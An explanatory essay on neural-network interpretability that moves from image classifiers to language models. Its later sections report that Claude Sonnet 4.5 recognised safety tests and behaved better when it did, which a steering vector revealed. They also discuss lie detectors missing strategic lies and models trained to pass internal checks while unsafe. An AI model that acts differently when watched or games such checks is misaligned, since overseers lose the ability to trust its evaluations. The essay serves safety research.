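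This objection applies to explanations that consist of a second, simpler model. A circuit is part of the original network, so its weights can't misdescribe the network, although the names people give the units can.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She offers four main comparisons:

| Task | Interpretable model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting re-arrest in Broward County, Florida | Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences | Error rates similar to COMPAS, a commercial system with over 130 factors |
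| Predicting credit default | An additive model | No less accurate than opaque models with explanations |
| Predicting failures in New York's electrical grid | Models with few variables | The most accurate, after researchers had used them to correct the data |
| Identifying birds in photographs | A CNN with an added "prototype" layer | About as accurate as the original CNN |

The three rules came from a program that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to lower the error by at least one percentage point. For example, three rules with 35% error would score 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 for ten rules with 30% error.

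Matching COMPAS doesn't show that simple rules can match a model people can't interpret. Rudin notes that COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. She has better evidence from wider studies of re-arrest, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods did about equally well. Simple rules also require fewer entries, which leaves less room for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

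For pictures, the evidence comes from the prototype networks. During training, the added layer picks out parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. A user who sees the prototypes and the weights therefore sees the actual last step of the calculation.

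However, an ordinary CNN still processes the image before that step. Two patches may count as similar because of the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or a blurred green background, and the prototype doesn't show which. Readers can therefore follow how the model reaches its final decision, but not how it measures similarity.

The experiments on CNNs support part of Rudin's position. Bau's rotation shows that a layer can become less legible without any gain in accuracy, so the two don't have to change together. Rudin's position also requires the reverse, that researchers can make a network more legible without losing accuracy. She argues from the Rashomon effect that this is often possible, since a large set of equally good models is likely to include an interpretable one.

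That is plausible for tables with a few dozen named variables, but less convincing for pictures, because a large collection of good models may not contain a simple one. The 50 equally accurate ResNets, for example, all had the same layered design and millions of weights. Rudin also grants that an interpretable model may be hard to find even where it exists. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that there had been some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

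### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Sullivan asks what scientists can learn from a network about the thing it models, such as a disease. She argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to that thing.

Her starting point is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated although no coin required a majority of its own kind. Someone who doesn't know how a programmer implemented the rule can still learn from the model how segregation could arise. To explain an actual city, one needs evidence that its residents move for this reason, which more detail about the program would not provide.

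Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she regards as equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma in photographs. Doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong.
- "Deep Patient", trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is weaker.
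- The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given one gay and one straight person, with five pictures of each, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The melanoma network and the one trained on dating photographs are equally opaque, but scientists can learn much more from the first, so something other than opacity must explain the difference. This is a good argument that the link matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because scientists might learn more from transparent versions of all three networks.

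Opacity can also be why the link between a network and what it models is uncertain. Knowledge about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network responds to the mole and not to a surgeon's marking on the skin beside it. Sullivan suggests checking this with saliency maps, but some of them failed Adebayo's tests, so the check requires a reliable way to inspect the network's internal workings.

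Moreover, Schelling wrote his own rule, so other researchers knew which claim about residents to test, whereas nobody writes down the regularity that a network has learned. Jensen (2025) also examines the analogy between machine-learning models and toy models like Schelling's in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Sullivan acknowledges in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, that machine-learning models start from data rather than a hypothesis.

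None of this counts against the research Amodei wants. He hopes to find out whether a model deceives its users, so he needs to understand the model itself. Sullivan treats that as a separate question and agrees that a black box can prevent people from answering it.

### From image classifiers to language models

Several ideas from the work on vision carried over to language models. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where researchers began applying Olah's approach to language models in 2021. Some units again represented single words or concepts, but most represented incoherent mixtures of them. Amodei writes that researchers had already attributed such units in vision models to superposition, and that the problem was much worse in language models.

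Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers interpret both convolutional networks and language models. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Gorton's autoencoder for InceptionV1's curve layer had eight features per unit. At that rate, all of InceptionV1 would have about 56,000 features, and Claude has more than 500 times as many. Examining each of Claude's features for one minute would take 57 years without a break. Anthropic therefore uses an AI system to describe them, which makes the descriptions harder to check. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them.

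Researchers can intervene on these features, as they did on the units of scene classifiers. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced circuits. When one model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to the answer Austin.

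The variety of tasks a language model performs creates a difficulty with no close parallel in vision. Zhou's team could remove a unit and measure how much worse the classifier became at recognizing each of 365 scene types, because those were its only outputs. There is no such list for a language model, so a unit that seems useless on a thousand prompts may matter on the next one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that models now hold long conversations and operate other software, and that chance affects which word comes next. All of this makes the computation more complicated than a single pass from picture to label.

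The same team reports technical obstacles that CNN researchers would recognise. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and features may be spread over several layers. Models also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablations harder to interpret.

### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that reverse-engineering networks from their smallest parts is a poor investment. They think researchers should begin with a model's large-scale properties, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules and psychologists explain decisions without going neuron by neuron.

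They also point to the difference in size between a model and its explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If such a short description captured the model, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A longer description loses less, but a summary of any length tends to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

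This is a strong argument against a complete explanation that fits in a paragraph, but a weaker one against partial explanations. No one can hold all of human anatomy in mind, but a surgeon can still look up how the knee is built. The worry about rare cases fits the evidence on CNNs better, because people who could predict a unit's extreme responses did much worse on slightly less extreme ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five lines of work that they consider disappointing. Two began with image classifiers, and the results for both are more mixed than they suggest. They cite Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo's tests, but maps based on the plain gradient passed. They also use pictures from Borowski's paper to show how strange feature visualisations can look, but in her experiment such visualisations helped people predict how units would respond.

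Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples from language models are more convincing. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed responsible for one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. These results make it hard to argue that the methods are reliable, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" if the edited scene classifiers or the handmade curve detectors count as returns.

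They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or suppress them. In support, they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. But the two bed units in the previous section showed that a part can do its job even if removing it changes nothing. Representation engineering also involves looking inside the network, since a pattern across many units is a direction. They disagree with Olah mainly about the scale at which to look.

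### More modest aims

Experience led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to a similar view of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations. The team came to regret this because it didn't know how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

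The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It turned out that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

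Anthropic's researchers responded with a *steering vector*, a direction they add to or subtract from a layer's activations. To make one, they can record the activations for two contrasting prompts and take the difference. Suppose two units have the values (3, 1) when a prompt looks like a test and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The difference is (2, 0), and subtracting it from (3, 4) during a later test gives (1, 4). When the researchers subtracted such a vector, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

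The behavioural tests failed because the model reacted to them, and intervening on its activations revealed what they had missed. The intervention also changed an estimate that Anthropic was using to assess the model before release, which brought it closer to informing a decision than anything in the CNN experiments. The 8% should still be treated with some caution, because subtracting a vector may push the activations into an unusual range, as may the ablations that set a unit to its average, and some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect. The DeepMind team calls this a central difficulty.

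Simple methods may be enough for other purposes too. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he finds boring but effective. A probe can detect information the model doesn't use, which is a serious weakness if the probe is meant to explain the model, but matters much less if it only has to raise an alarm at the right time.

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* keeps ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and proposes to judge it by practical results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that pure research is a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance. The DeepMind team recognises a related danger, that researchers may get better at the chosen task without getting closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly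 and still miss strategic lies.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) has lower expectations than Amodei. He doubts that current research, on interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, and he recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He also mentions other layers, such as honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

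How much an extra safety check helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the others. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 of 100 dangerous flaws and internal checks miss 50. If their failures are independent, only ten flaws escape both. If the internal checks miss all 20 flaws that the tests miss, they catch nothing new. Amodei therefore recommends that developers be very hesitant to train production models on the results of internal checks, since a model trained to pass them could do so while still being unsafe.
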